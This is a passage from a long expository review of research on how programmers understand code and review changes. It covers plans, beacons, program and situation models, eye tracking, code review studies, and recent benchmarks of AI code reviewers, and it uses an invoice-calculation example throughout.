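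Results about who benefits from meaningful names are less consistent. The *Extended Online Appendix* summarises a 1994 study by Barbee Teasley in which nonsense names made it harder for novices to work out what a program was for, but had no effect on experienced programmers. Both of the later studies found that developers benefited. The size of the benefit probably depends on how much a reader can infer from the rest of the code, and an experienced reader can infer a lot from a short program with a familiar structure.

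Avidan and Feitelson used less familiar code in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*. They took six functions from popular Java libraries and asked nine professional developers to explain what each one did. They hid the functions' own names throughout. For each function, some developers saw the original variable names from the start. The others first saw single letters, and the experimenter revealed the real names in two stages after they had answered or run out of time. The table shows how long developers took to answer correctly, except where it notes wrong answers.

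| What the function does | Original names | Single letters at first |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses part of a list | 2.5–8 minutes | 7–19 minutes |
| Finds the first place where any of several pieces of text occurs | 2–7 minutes | 12.5–22 minutes |
| Extracts the text between two markers | 6–15 minutes | 15–18 minutes |
| Repeats a piece of text | 3.5–6.5 minutes | 5–11 minutes |
| Replaces certain characters with others | 4.5–10 minutes, but two of four people were wrong | 8–12 minutes, all correct |
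| Shortens a text by replacing its middle | One person was wrong and one gave up after 21 minutes | Similar times, all correct |

The original names gave readers a significant advantage for the first three functions. They also helped readers notice details in the code. Everyone who read the list-reversing function with single-letter names missed the significance of a `- 1`, which makes the function stop just before the end position it receives. They understood it only when they saw that the position was called `endIndexExclusive`.

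The original names did harm for the last two functions in the table. The character-replacing function has inputs called `searchChars` and `replaceChars`, and it replaces each character separately. If the inputs are "ab" and "xy", it turns every a into x and every b into y, so "cabbage" becomes "cxyyxge". An ordinary text replacement would change only the "ab" and produce "cxybage". Three of the four developers who saw the original names at the start thought the function did an ordinary text replacement. One of them corrected himself after reading further. The other two could see the whole function but wanted only to confirm their first interpretation, and they kept it.

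Developers who first saw this function with single-letter names all understood it at or before the stage when the experimenter revealed the first real names. A misleading name may therefore confuse readers less if they have already studied the statements. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on a handful of people, but it suggests that a reviewer who suspects a name is misleading could usefully read the function's body before its name and description.

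Avidan and Feitelson noticed the bad names in these functions only during the experiment. Because they had not chosen the functions for their bad names, they concluded that such names are probably common in professional code, though six functions are too few to estimate how common.

### When experience makes errors more likely

If experts rely on expectations more than novices do, there should be code that experts get wrong more often. Hansen, Goldstone and Lumsdaine (2013), in *What Makes Code Hard to Understand?*, looked for such cases. They asked 162 people with some Python experience to predict the exact output of ten short programs. People with more Python experience did better overall, but one program reversed the pattern. In outline, it worked like this:

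```
x_btwn = between(x, low, high)
y_btwn = between(y, low, high)
print(x_btwn)
print(y_btwn)
print(common(x, y))
```

The program picks out the numbers in each of two lists that fall within a certain range. Its last line then prints the numbers that the two original lists have in common, which are 8, 9 and 0. But 22% of participants answered that it would print only 8, and more experienced participants were more likely to make this mistake. One participant later explained that they had compared the two filtered lists because that seemed the logical next step. Programmers usually use what they calculate, so a reader who has learned this convention can easily misread `x`, an original list, as `x_btwn`, its filtered version.

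Experience had different effects with other programs. Some participants saw three functions defined in a different order from the one in which the program used them. This slowed experienced Python programmers less than others, perhaps because they had often seen such code. Another program used a plus sign first to add numbers and then to join pieces of text. This slowed experienced programmers more than inexperienced ones, and Hansen and colleagues suggest that the experienced programmers expected nearby plus signs to mean the same thing.

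Another program passed the number 4 to the functions `add_1` and `twice` but never stored their results, so the number stayed at 4. About half the participants answered as if the functions had changed it. Python experience made this error less likely, but many experienced participants still made it. Experts can learn to watch for traps they have met often, but they may be more likely than novices to miss an unusual departure from a familiar pattern. Most participants took part online for 75 cents and had little reason to check their answers, so their error rates may differ from those of careful reviewers.

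### Delocalized plans

In all these experiments, readers could have corrected a mistaken expectation by looking more closely at the code on the page. In larger programs, the evidence may be in a different file. Letovsky and Soloway's *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension* examines how delocalized plans, whose parts are scattered through a program, lead readers to plausible but wrong conclusions.

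Six professional programmers, four of them experienced maintainers, were filmed as they added a feature to a database of names and addresses. The program had about 300 lines of Fortran, divided into 15 routines, and came with good documentation. Users could already delete a record, and the new feature had to let them restore it during the same session. Three of the six programmers finished within the 90 minutes allowed.

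One programmer used the existing routine for deleting records as a model for the new one. In it he found a line that he did not understand:

```
NCHNGE = NCHNGE + 1
```

He looked up `NCHNGE` in the documentation and read that it held the number of changes to the database during the session. He asked himself, "Is restoring a record a change? I guess so", and copied the line into his new routine. But the program counted changes for a reason that he could have learned only from its main routine, which he was not looking at:

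```
IF (NCHNGE .NE. 0) CALL PUTDB( ... )
```

At the end of a session, this line saves the database if the number of changes is not zero. Restoring a deleted record puts the database back as it was, so the new routine should have subtracted one from the count. Because of his error, the program would sometimes save an unchanged database. This only wasted time, but a similar misunderstanding could do more damage in another program.

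The programmer noticed the puzzling line and consulted the documentation, so he had not been careless. The documentation described what the variable held, which Letovsky and Soloway call its role, but not why the program needed it, which they call its goal. They recommended documenting both, but had not yet tested whether this would prevent such errors.

Another line in the same program shows how experience can cut an investigation short. The routine for deleting records ends by setting the variable `IREC` to zero. The documentation explained that `IREC` gave the position of the current record, or zero if there was none. One programmer found the line very confusing, so he traced the variable through the program and discovered that the line stopped a later search from reusing the deleted record. A more experienced programmer immediately reasoned that a deleted record no longer exists, so its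 position should be zero. His explanation fitted the documentation but was wrong, and as a result his version of the program ran unnecessary searches.

Six people are too few to establish that experienced programmers make this mistake more often. Letovsky and Soloway did not give anyone a version of the program with the related lines side by side, so they could not measure how much the distance between the lines contributed to the mistake. But their recordings show that professionals can misunderstand a line after reading it carefully and checking its documentation.

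Von Mayrhauser and Vans write that experts abandon doubtful hypotheses much faster than novices do. This helps only once they have a doubt, and a wrong explanation that fits all the nearby code gives them no reason for one. Letovsky and Soloway thought programmers were most likely to leave an assumption unchecked when checking looked laborious, the assumption looked plausible and little seemed to depend on it. The invoice change could easily look this way to a reviewer. Finding every use of `amount_owed` means searching the codebase, the function still appears to do what its name suggests, and the change adds only one short condition.

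## Reading line by line and building two models

A reader who has no useful guess about a program's purpose has to start from its statements. This is bottom-up comprehension, and it often involves tracing. The Python function below has an uninformative name.

```
def f(a, x):
    low = 0
    high = len(a) - 1
    while low <= high:
        middle = (low + high) // 2
        if a[middle] == x:
            return middle
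        if a[middle] < x:
            low = middle + 1
        else:
            high = middle - 1
    return -1
```

Suppose that `a` is the list [1, 3, 5, 7, 9] and `x` is 7. Python counts positions from zero, so the 1 is at position 0 and the 9 at position 4. The `//` sign divides and rounds down. A reader who traces the loop gets this:

| Pass | `low` | `high` | `middle` | Value at `middle` | What happens |
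|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 is less than 7, so `low` becomes 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 | The values match, so the function returns 3 |

The reader now knows what ran, but not what it is for. To work that out, they have to notice that each pass either finds the value or roughly halves the range left to search. They can then treat the loop as a single chunk, the binary search described earlier, which finds the position of a value in an ordered list. The last step, working out what the search is used for, takes knowledge from outside the function. For example, if `a` holds a customer's invoice numbers, the function finds an invoice.

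Knowing the function's purpose can expose problems that tracing it does not. A binary search works only on an ordered list, but the function does not check the order. A reader who knows that this company sorts its invoices by due date will realise that the function may fail to find an invoice that exists.

Tracing is exact, but each trace covers only one input. If the author had written `low < high` instead of `low <= high`, the trace for 7 would look the same. But in a search for 9, `low` and `high` would both reach 4, the loop would stop too early, and the function would return -1 as if 9 were missing. To choose 9 as a test, a reader needs to understand that the range can shrink to a single item.

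### Pennington's experiments with professionals

In the 1980s Nancy Pennington of the University of Chicago investigated whether experienced programmers also begin with how the code runs. If they recognise plans immediately, as Soloway and Ehrlich's work suggested, they should store the lines of a plan together in memory. Or they might first divide a program into sequences, loops and conditions, based on its control flow, the order in which its statements run.

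*Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations In Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs* (Pennington, 1986), the report version of Pennington's 1987 article, describes two studies. One program in the first study calculates the average size of customers' orders. An early line sets the total to zero, a nearby line reads the first record, and a line inside the loop adds each order to the total. The lines that set and increase the total belong to the same plan, but the line that sets it is in the same opening sequence as the line that reads the first record.

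Pennington used priming to find out which lines people stored together. People recognise something faster if they have just seen something closely linked to it in their memory. Her subjects were 80 professional programmers, half working in COBOL and half in FORTRAN, with about ten years of professional experience on average. They studied eight 15-line pieces of code for four and a half minutes each. They then saw individual lines and had to say whether each had been in the code.

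Participants recognised a line 105 milliseconds faster after a line from the same control-flow unit than after one from the same plan. Among the quarter of participants who understood the code best, the difference was 237 milliseconds. Both differences are small compared with the 2.7 seconds or so that a correct answer took. The overall result was statistically significant across participants but narrowly missed significance across the lines tested, so it is less certain to hold for other code.

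The programmers also answered 48 questions about the code from memory. The examples in the table are paraphrases of questions about the order-averaging program.

| Kind of question | Example | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Single operation | Does the total start at zero? | 15% |
| Control flow | Does the program count the last record in the file? | 21% |
| Data flow (how one value affects another) | Does the number of clients affect the average for active clients? | 28% |
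| State (what is true at a given moment) | Does the record number have a known value when the program reaches its exit? | 30% |
| Function (what the program achieves) | Does the program calculate an average? | 34% |

These results contradicted Pennington's prediction that function and data flow would come first. They also challenge the idea that experts understand a short program by immediately matching it to a stored plan. However, the code had no comments or surrounding program to suggest its purpose, so top-down readers had few clues. Pennington accepted that plans might still matter at a later stage.

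### From the program to the real world

Pennington's second study used a more natural task. She invited back 40 of the programmers, 20 for each language, whose comprehension scores had been in the top or bottom quarter. They received a 200-line program that a firm used in designing industrial plants. It tracked how much space a building had for cables and which cables would go there. The programmers studied it for 45 minutes, summarised it and answered 20 questions. They then had 30 minutes to modify it, after which they summarised it again and answered another 20 questions.

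After the study period, they made the fewest errors on control flow, slightly more on data flow, and more still on function and state. In their summaries, 57% of the statements described procedures, such as reading a file and comparing records, and only 13% described what the program achieved. After the modification, they made fewer errors on data flow and function than on control flow.

Pennington explained this with a theory of how people read ordinary text, which Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch had published in 1983. They proposed that readers form one representation of the text itself and another of the situation it describes. For code, the representation of the text is the program model, which covers how the program runs, such as how the Chicago program compares and adds numbers. The representation of the situation is the situation model, which covers what the program does in terms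 of the real-world problem, in this case checking whether the cables will fit.

Readers seem to build the program model first because it gives them the events that they then explain in the situation model. Pennington had no group that spent the extra 30 minutes only reading, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of modifying the program from that of more time. However, she had half the programmers think aloud throughout, and their answers changed more than those of the silent half. Since both halves had the same amount of time, she concluded that time alone did not cause the change. Explaining code to somebody may therefore help a reader think about its purpose.

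*Expert Programmer Comprehension of Computer Programs* (Pennington, 1986) also compares the best and worst readers, and reports that the best moved back and forth between the program and the real world. After working out a procedure, they translated it into cables and buildings, and returned to the code if the result made no sense. When they formed an idea about the building design, they checked it against the code.

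The weakest readers mostly stuck to one of the two models. Some followed the code in great detail but rarely asked why it did what it did. Others saw a variable name or a single action and jumped to a story about the building, sometimes a rather fanciful one. All were experienced professionals, so years in the job did not guarantee the habit of connecting the two models. It is still unclear whether the habit caused the better understanding, because people who understand a program well will also find it easier to connect its parts to the real world. Pennington did not train the weaker readers to connect the two models and then retest them.

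In the earlier invoice change, the program model includes the fact that the new function adds up only overdue invoices. The situation model includes a customer whose bill is due next week. A reader who connects the two will ask whether that customer really owes nothing, then look for code that depends on the answer.

Even the stronger group in the second study got about 40% of the first set of questions wrong, after an adjustment for guessing, and the weaker group got about 60% wrong. Both groups had to answer without looking at the code, so Pennington did not take these scores to mean they would make the same mistakes at work. She was more concerned that some participants seemed very sure of their understanding, although she had not measured confidence.

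### Switching between directions

In Pennington's account, readers mostly work upwards from the code, while in Brooks's they work downwards from a hypothesis. Von Mayrhauser and Vans argued that a programmer working on a large system does both. Their integrated model combines Pennington's program and situation models with a top-down process based on Soloway's work. The reader draws on the same store of knowledge for all three and can switch between them at any time.

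Which approach a reader uses depends largely on how familiar the code is. Someone who has maintained several invoicing systems can start by looking for the parts such systems usually have, but a reader new to this kind of program has to begin with the control flow. The same person may also switch approaches within a single file. For example, a reader working through unfamiliar statements may recognise a sort, form a hypothesis about what the program sorts and look for evidence. If the search leads to code they don't recognise, they go back to reading line by line.

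Anything the reader learns in one model is available to the others. Von Mayrhauser and Vans give the example of the line `pcboards = pcboards - sold`, which subtracts one number from another in the program model and reduces the stock of circuit boards by the number sold in the situation model. The second meaning may lead the reader to expect code that orders more boards when the stock runs low, which is a top-down hypothesis.

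The integrated model describes large-scale maintenance better than either older theory. Soloway's theory explained little about how programmers understand unfamiliar code, and Pennington's left out higher-level knowledge of software design and of the field where the program is used. But the integrated model is hard to disprove because it lets programmers switch approaches at any moment, so almost any sequence of reading fits it. The evidence for it came from observing programmers, and von Mayrhauser and Vans called for experiments to test the program and situation models.

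### How much of a program to read

A reader must also decide how much code to read. In *Mental models and software maintenance* (1987), Littman, Pinto and colleagues analysed videos of experienced programmers adding a feature to a personnel database. Some used a systematic strategy, tracing how data moved through the whole program before they changed anything. Others used an as-needed strategy, studying only the parts they expected to change. In results the group first presented in 1986, only the systematic readers modified the program successfully. They had learned how the parts of the program affected one another.

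Five years later, Koenemann and Robertson found no systematic readers in *Expert Problem Solving Strategies for Program Comprehension*. Each of their 12 programmers made one of four changes to a text-formatting program, such as adding bold type or centring the headers and footers. The program had 636 lines of Pascal, divided into a short main part and 39 procedures and functions. The programmers asked for one piece of code or documentation at a time and explained each request.

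On average they looked at only a fifth of the procedures and functions, which contained less than a third of the lines. Nobody read more than about half the code, and one person read only a tenth. They rarely traced the execution in detail (the researchers saw only two cases) and instead guessed from names. One programmer who had found a routine for printing footers correctly predicted that there would be another called `puthead`, and added that he didn't really care where the program used it.

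The as-needed readers in this study generally did well, though they missed some interactions between distant parts of the program. Koenemann and Robertson thought most of these mistakes would have become obvious if the programmers had been able to run their code. Running the code is less likely to expose a mistake like the one in the invoice change, which produces no error message. A test would reveal it only if someone had thought to check the credit limit of a customer with a bill not yet due.

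Koenemann and Robertson attributed the difference between the two studies to the size of their program. Reading everything is practical in a small program, but it takes longer with every added routine, and nobody can read all of a codebase with millions of lines. The task probably matters too. A programmer centring a header needs to find the few lines that print it, while one adding a feature that changes stored data needs to know which other routines rely on that data, and those routines may be anywhere.

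This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it by giving similar programmers the same task in a small and a large program. Littman and colleagues also didn't assign programmers to strategies, so the systematic readers may have been better programmers who would have succeeded anyway.

If size and task do explain the difference, readers of a large codebase can systematically read whatever a change could affect, rather than reading everything or only what looks relevant. For the invoice change, they could ignore how the program prints letters and follow the total from `amount_owed` to every place that uses it. This would lead them to the credit limits even if they hadn't suspected at the start that credit was involved.

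### What eye movements reveal

These studies relied on what programmers said, answered or asked to see. Eye trackers can also record the order in which people look at the code. In 2015 Teresa Busjahn and co-authors compared readers' eye movements with two orders, from top to bottom and the order in which the statements run. Peitek, Siegmund and Apel write in *What Drives the Reading Order of Programmers?* that such research suggested novices read code more like ordinary text, while experts tend to follow its execution.

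That seemed to show a difference in skill, but the layout of the code also affects reading order. If the main part of a program is at the bottom and uses functions defined above it, anybody who follows the execution has to jump around. If the program runs straight from top to bottom, reading line by line and following the execution are the same. Peitek and colleagues repeated the earlier work with this in mind and, according to *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience* (2023), found that the difference in reading order came mainly from the execution order of the code samples. The 2023 researchers had not balanced their own samples for execution order, so they did not use reading order as a measure.

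In Pennington's earlier study, COBOL programmers made more errors on control flow than FORTRAN programmers did. Layout may be part of the reason, because the instructions that a loop repeats are often further down the listing in COBOL, whereas in FORTRAN they are usually where the loop begins. However, the two groups also differed in other ways.

Experience may still affect how people read, even if it has little effect on the order. *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience* summarises earlier work in which experts looked at each point for less time, skipped more of the code and were less likely to look at the same piece again. In *GazePrinter* (2026), experts exploring an unfamiliar codebase read no more than 58 lines in any file. The researchers then showed a group of mostly novices where the experts had looked. This group read the files in a significantly different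 order from a similar group without this help, and kept to a more similar order of modules on a second task.

Novices can therefore pick up parts of an expert's route without understanding the code. The experts presumably skipped lines because they could already guess their contents, but a novice who skips the same lines may not know what they do.

Another experiment also gives reason not to infer understanding from eye movements. In *From Tokens to Structure*, Su, Brasser and colleagues (2026) showed 53 people three short Java programs. One appeared all at once, one character by character, as in some AI chat tools, and one in meaningful pieces, with the outline of a loop before its details. They got usable eye-tracking data from 44 participants.

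When code appeared gradually, people looked at fewer points for longer and were less likely to go back to earlier lines. They also looked at each point for longer when the code arrived in meaningful pieces than when it arrived character by character. But average scores on a seven-question comprehension quiz were almost the same for these two versions, at 5.00 and 4.93. Participants could look at the code again during this quiz, which might have hidden a difference, but scores on another quiz without the code were also close, at 4.36 and 4.43. A change in how people look at code therefore doesn't have to change what they understand, though the participants were all beginners or intermediates, and experts might respond differently.

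### Predicting readers' answers

The theories in this section explain how people read code, but none can predict how a particular person will answer a question about a particular piece of code. In *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026) tried to make such predictions with Centaur, an AI model of human behaviour. Centaur's developers built it by further training the language model Llama 3.1 on people's responses in 160 psychology experiments. The experiments tested things like memory and gambling choices, and their tasks were much simpler than reading a program.

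Lehmen and colleagues gave both models the tasks from nine earlier studies of program comprehension and recorded the probability that each model assigned to each participant's responses. They scored each prediction by the negative logarithm of that probability, so lower scores are better. Centaur averaged 1.63 and Llama 1.85, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 20% and 16%. Centaur did better in seven of the nine studies, but the overall improvement was small.

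The researchers then removed parts of each model's input to find out what it was using. Centaur's advantage grew when they removed a participant's earlier answers from both models' input, and shrank when they removed the code or the task description. Llama had apparently relied more on patterns in the earlier answers, and Centaur more on the task itself. This suggests that some general habits of human thinking carry over to reading code.

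Centaur's advantage over Llama was less consistent for code that researchers had chosen because it often misleads readers. In the three studies that used such code, Centaur did better than Llama in one, about the same in another and slightly worse in the third. Somebody deciding what to read carefully would benefit most from good predictions about this kind of code.

About half of all responses were ratings of the code's readability, which measure opinion more than understanding. Most of the rest were short answers, such as a program's output. Predicting these answers correctly need not show whether the reader traced the code, recognised a plan or guessed from a name, so researchers cannot yet use Centaur to settle the disagreements between theories of comprehension.

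## How a reviewer comes to understand a change

In most of the experiments so far, people read one version of a program and had to say what it did. A reviewer has to picture the code before and after the change, usually while seeing only the lines that differ, and also judge whether the new version is what somebody wanted.

Suppose the author of the invoice change edited `amount_owed` because a colleague had asked for reminder letters that mention only overdue bills. The letters will be right, but a reviewer who knows about the request can see that the author redefined what customers owe when only the letters needed to change. The reviewer might suggest leaving `amount_owed` alone and writing a separate function, `amount_overdue`.

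In *Code Review Comprehension*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025) point out other ways that reviewing differs from ordinary reading. Reviewers often see the same change several times as the author revises it, usually know part of the program already, and can ask the author questions. The researchers extended Stanley Letovsky's older model of comprehension to describe how reviewers work under these conditions.

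### Letovsky's model

Letovsky asked professional programmers to think aloud while they worked out what a program did, and analysed their questions and guesses in *Cognitive processes in program comprehension* (1987). As von Mayrhauser and Vans describe it, his model has three parts. The knowledge base holds what the reader already knows, such as programming plans, rules of discourse and facts about the business. The assimilation process matches code and documents with this knowledge to produce the third part, the mental model.

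The mental model has three layers. The specification layer contains the program's goals, and the implementation layer contains its data and functions. Between them, the annotation layer links each goal to the code that achieves it. In the invoice example, "letters mention only overdue bills" is a goal, the condition `and invoice.overdue` is part of the implementation, and an annotation connects the two. Letovsky called an unresolved link a dangling purpose. A reviewer has one if they know that credit limits must stay the same but haven't found the code that ensures this.

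Readers fill the gaps with conjectures, which range from wild guesses to near certainties. A "why" conjecture concerns the purpose of some code, such as why it checks the due date. A "how" conjecture concerns the method, such as how the program chooses who receives a letter. A "what" conjecture classifies something, for example `overdue` as a stored value that somebody has to keep up to date.

Letovsky's readers were opportunistic, meaning that they worked top-down or bottom-up depending on which seemed likely to teach them more at that moment.

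### How experienced reviewers work

Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues observed ten reviewers, seeking people whom others recommended as great reviewers or who had at least ten years of reviewing experience. On a video call, each reviewer thought aloud while reviewing changes from their own queue, then answered questions about what they had done. The 25 changes ranged from 2 to 34,520 lines, though the largest was mostly an automatically generated file. The reviewers approved five, requested revisions to 11 and left comments on the other nine.

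The researchers used these sessions to derive their Code Review Comprehension Model, in which a review has three stages: building context, inspecting the code and making a decision.

In 23 of the 25 reviews, the reviewer started by building context. Reviewers used the pull request's title and description in 21 reviews, the issue tracker (where a team records bugs and requests) in 11, and the existing discussion in ten. In a fifth of the sessions they also had to consult other pull requests. From this context they learned what the change was for and how hard it would be to review, and they formed expectations about the code. One reviewer read that a change would add a counter for "lazy loads", pieces of data that a program fetches only when needed, and correctly predicted that the code would count them for each request and write the number to a log.

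Reviewers needed less of this preparation if they had helped write the original request or had already agreed on a solution with the author. In the two reviews that skipped the stage, the reviewers already had enough context.

During inspection, they mainly read code, and the size of the change affected how. They generally read small changes from top to bottom, up to about six files and 176 lines. For larger ones they used other strategies:

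- Some started with the easy parts, such as documentation or renamed variables, to get them out of the way.
- Some started with the core of the change and followed the data and the execution from there.
- Some divided the change into portions, for example by feature, by file or by commit (a saved step in the author's work). The researchers call this chunking, but it is a way of organising the reading and differs from the chunks in a reader's memory.

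Reading a change in portions can hide how its parts fit together, so in two reviews the reviewer finished by reading the whole change in order. In four reviews, the reviewer also ran the code.

As reviewers inspected a change, they compared it with up to two imagined versions. The expected solution is what the reviewer thinks the author probably did, and the ideal solution is the best one the reviewer can think of. For the invoice change, a reviewer might expect an edit to the code that prints letters and consider a separate `amount_overdue` function ideal. The actual change matches neither, which should prompt a question. Reviewers did not insist on their ideal, and one was willing to accept a solution they considered no better, as long as it solved the problem without causing others later.

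Expectations made reviews faster. One reviewer said, "This is pretty much what I expected to see. So I'll just approve it". The evidence on misleading names suggests caution, because readers who look only for confirmation can miss code that does something else. In the invoice change, for example, a reviewer who expects a new condition about due dates will find one, and may not notice if it does something different from what they expected.

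### When reviewers decide they understand enough

Reviewers finished when they had checked the parts they considered necessary, understood them as well as they wanted to, and dealt with their notes and any open discussions. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues distinguished full reviews from focused ones, which covered only certain aspects, and partial ones, which covered only some of the code. One reviewer who read only part of a large change said it was "impossible to fit [it] into my head". In shallow reviews, the reviewer understood the change superficially and relied on other evidence, such as passing tests or a colleague's expertise.

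Stopping before understanding the whole change can be reasonable if somebody else understands the rest, or if the reviewer will see the change again before it is merged. But some reviewers stopped because they ran out of time or energy. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues cite research by Enrico Fregnan and co-authors, who found that reviewers left fewer comments on files that appeared later in a change and were worse at finding defects in the last ones.

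The study describes in detail how respected reviewers work, but it does not show which habits make them good. The researchers did not check whether the reviewers' mental models were correct, count the faults they missed, or compare them with novices.

### What reviews find

Earlier research at Microsoft suggests that limited understanding affects what reviewers find. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) observed and interviewed 17 developers and testers, sorted 570 review comments by subject, and surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers. The most common main reason for reviewing was to find defects, which 44% of the programmers ranked first. But only 14% of the comments were about defects, while 29% suggested improvements such as making code clearer or removing unused lines. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 were about logic errors,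 such as a wrong condition, and only six were about high-level problems.

In interviews, many reviewers said their main difficulty was understanding the change, especially the reason for it. Questions and answers about what the code meant were the second most common type of comment. In the survey, programmers said finding defects required more understanding than any other aim of review, and most said they took longer to review unfamiliar files. A reviewer who doesn't understand a change can still comment on its formatting, and one senior developer had seen reviewers do this while missing security problems.

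Review comments are an imperfect measure because authors can ignore them. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014) therefore examines the edits that authors made during review. The researchers considered more than 30 projects that claimed to review their code, but found only two that consistently did: ConQAT, a tool for monitoring software quality, and GROMACS, which simulates the movement of molecules. They classified more than 1,400 edits. About 75% made the code easier to maintain without affecting what it did, and about 25% changed its behaviour. The proportions were similar in both projects, despite their different languages and review procedures. Edits to code comments were the most common kind, at about 20%, and renaming made up another 10%.

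Edits to names and comments may be more useful than these figures suggest, because later readers will use those names and comments to form expectations. Renaming `amount_owed` would not change what the program does, but it could stop the next programmer from using the function for credit limits. One edit to a program's behaviour could also matter more than many edits to its comments.

Neither study shows how many faults the reviewers missed. A low share of defect comments could mean that the code had few defects or that the reviewers did not understand it well enough to find them. Bacchelli and Bird's interviews support the second explanation, at least for the Microsoft teams.

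### The abilities a reviewer needs

The table combines these studies of review with the earlier theories of comprehension.

| A reviewer must be able to | In the invoice change | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise what the changed lines do | See that the new condition narrows a running total | Chunks and programming plans |
| Work out what happens in particular cases | Follow an unpaid invoice that is due next week through both versions | Tracing |
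| Check names and descriptions against the code | Notice that `amount_owed` no longer returns what the customer owes | Beacons and rules of discourse |
| Predict what the change should contain and notice what is missing | Expect an edit to the letters and find none | Top-down hypotheses and the expected solution |
| Connect the code to the real world | Ask whether a customer with a bill due next week really owes nothing | Program and situation models |
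| Find distant code that depends on the change | Trace the total to the credit limits | Systematic reading, to uncover delocalized plans |
| Judge whether the change serves its purpose | Compare the edit with the request for new letters | Links between goals and code, and "why" conjectures |
| Think of a better solution | Suggest a separate `amount_overdue` function | Programming plans and the ideal solution |
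| Know what they have not understood | Hold back approval until they have checked the credit limits | Dangling purposes and the choice of scope |

Recognising and tracing code depend mostly on general programming knowledge. Finding dependencies and judging purpose depend more on knowledge of the codebase, some of which a reviewer can look up. A person may be good at some of these abilities and poor at others, and practising one may not improve the rest. None of the studies of review measured the abilities separately.

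### Whether people must still read the code

Tools can now do part of this work. An AI reviewer can list every use of `amount_owed` in seconds, and an automated test can check many more cases than a person could trace. People therefore disagree about how much of the code a human still has to understand.

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) analysed the arguments in a sample of 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads. A language model labelled the passages, and the researchers then manually developed a theory of 26 factors and 67 relationships between them. Some practitioners in the sample want AI to review the code or agents to check their own work. Others want people to audit what a change is for and how it fits the design, without reading each line. Their opponents reply that automated reviewers catch style problems but miss subtle faults,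 such as those that appear only when many people use a system at once.

Most relationships in the theory have a clear direction. For example, a heavier workload makes reviews less thorough. But practitioners disagreed about whether fully automated review improves or harms the quality and security of code. Agarwal and colleagues present their theory as a set of claims to test. The sample probably contains too many enthusiasts and people with products to sell, and AI may have written some of the texts.

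#### The case for reading less

Programmers already rely on a lot of code they have never read. In his 2025 keynote *Theories of Program Comprehension in the Age of LLMs*, LaToza connects the dispute to information hiding, the principle that a programmer should be able to use software without knowing how it works inside. His example is an indexing program that David Parnas used to illustrate the principle in 1972. Programmers then had to write most of such a program themselves, but libraries now provide almost all of it. If people can trust a library because of its documented behaviour, they could perhaps trust AI-written code that meets a specification and passes its tests.

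LaToza also explains where this comparison fails. Language models make more mistakes than the developers of established libraries. Hidden details can still affect users, for example by making a program slow. And according to Hyrum's law, once an interface has enough users, each of its observable behaviors will have somebody depending on it, including behaviors its developers never promised. For example, the credit-limit code depends on `amount_owed` including bills that are not yet due.

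Tests may not catch such problems, because an agent that misunderstood the request could write tests based on the same misunderstanding, and those tests would pass. LaToza notes that unit tests, which check small pieces of a program, can build trust that code does what it should. His slide has only question marks for qualities such as speed and ease of maintenance.

He suggests that small teams of experts could build the difficult components and everyone else could use AI to make small, short-lived programs from them. That would reduce the need to read the small programs' code, but it barely addresses large systems that people maintain for years.

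#### How well AI reviewers find faults

The best evidence that AI could take over much of the search for faults comes from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. They collected bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, and traced each one to the pull request that introduced it. AI agents then reviewed that pull request without knowing that it contained a bug. The agents could explore the rest of the codebase, and succeeded if one of their five most serious comments identified the bug.

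The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs in 1,000 changes from open-source projects. An older model in the same family, Opus 4.6, had found 47.7%. Yang and colleagues say the two results were five months apart. Scores were rising so quickly that newer models probably do better still.

The best agent found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change was merged, and 64.2% of those that people discovered only later. The second figure shows that AI can find many bugs that human reviewers miss. The results cannot show whether AI or human reviewers are better overall, because the human reviewers had by definition found all the bugs in the first set and none in the second. The benchmark also leaves out bugs that nobody has discovered, and it does not penalise agents for false alarms among their five comments.

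The agents did less well on large or varied changes and on bugs that required reasoning about distant code. Their performance also fell by up to 25.5% on another 800 changes from a large company's private code. Yang and colleagues attribute this drop partly to the bugs, more of which required knowledge of the project that was not visible in the diff. Misleading descriptions and comments also fooled some agents, as they do human readers.

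Other benchmarks give lower figures. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (March 2026) reported that AI reviewers raised about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that the best systems they tested detected about a third of known defects. They used older models, including GPT-5.2, and in the simplest set-up the model read the diff once and could not explore the codebase. They also tested Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, and judged 78% of its comments useful, although it found only 8.1% of the known defects. A team that judges an AI reviewer by how sensible its comments look could therefore greatly overestimate how many defects it catches.

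Counting how many AI comments developers resolve is no more reliable. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites research in which 60–70% of AI comments remained unresolved. Developers at the company Beko resolved 73.8% of automated comments, according to *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026). That paper also explains that such figures are hard to interpret because closing a discussion does not show that anyone has fixed the fault.

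#### Intent and unwritten requirements

These benchmarks test whether an AI can find a known fault, but not whether it can tell that a working change is the wrong one to make. Pereira and colleagues argue that review is hard to automate fully because it depends on the author's intent, context outside the diff, and design judgements on which even experts disagree.

LaToza's earlier research with Brad Myers supports the point about intent. They collected questions about code that developers found hard to answer, and the largest category, with 42 questions, was about why the code was the way it was, such as why somebody had chosen one approach over another, or whether an oddity was deliberate, accidental or a hack. Reading the code often isn't enough to answer such questions. When an agent writes the code, there may also be no author who can answer them, and some practitioners in Agarwal and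 colleagues' sample said this left them to reconstruct the intent themselves.

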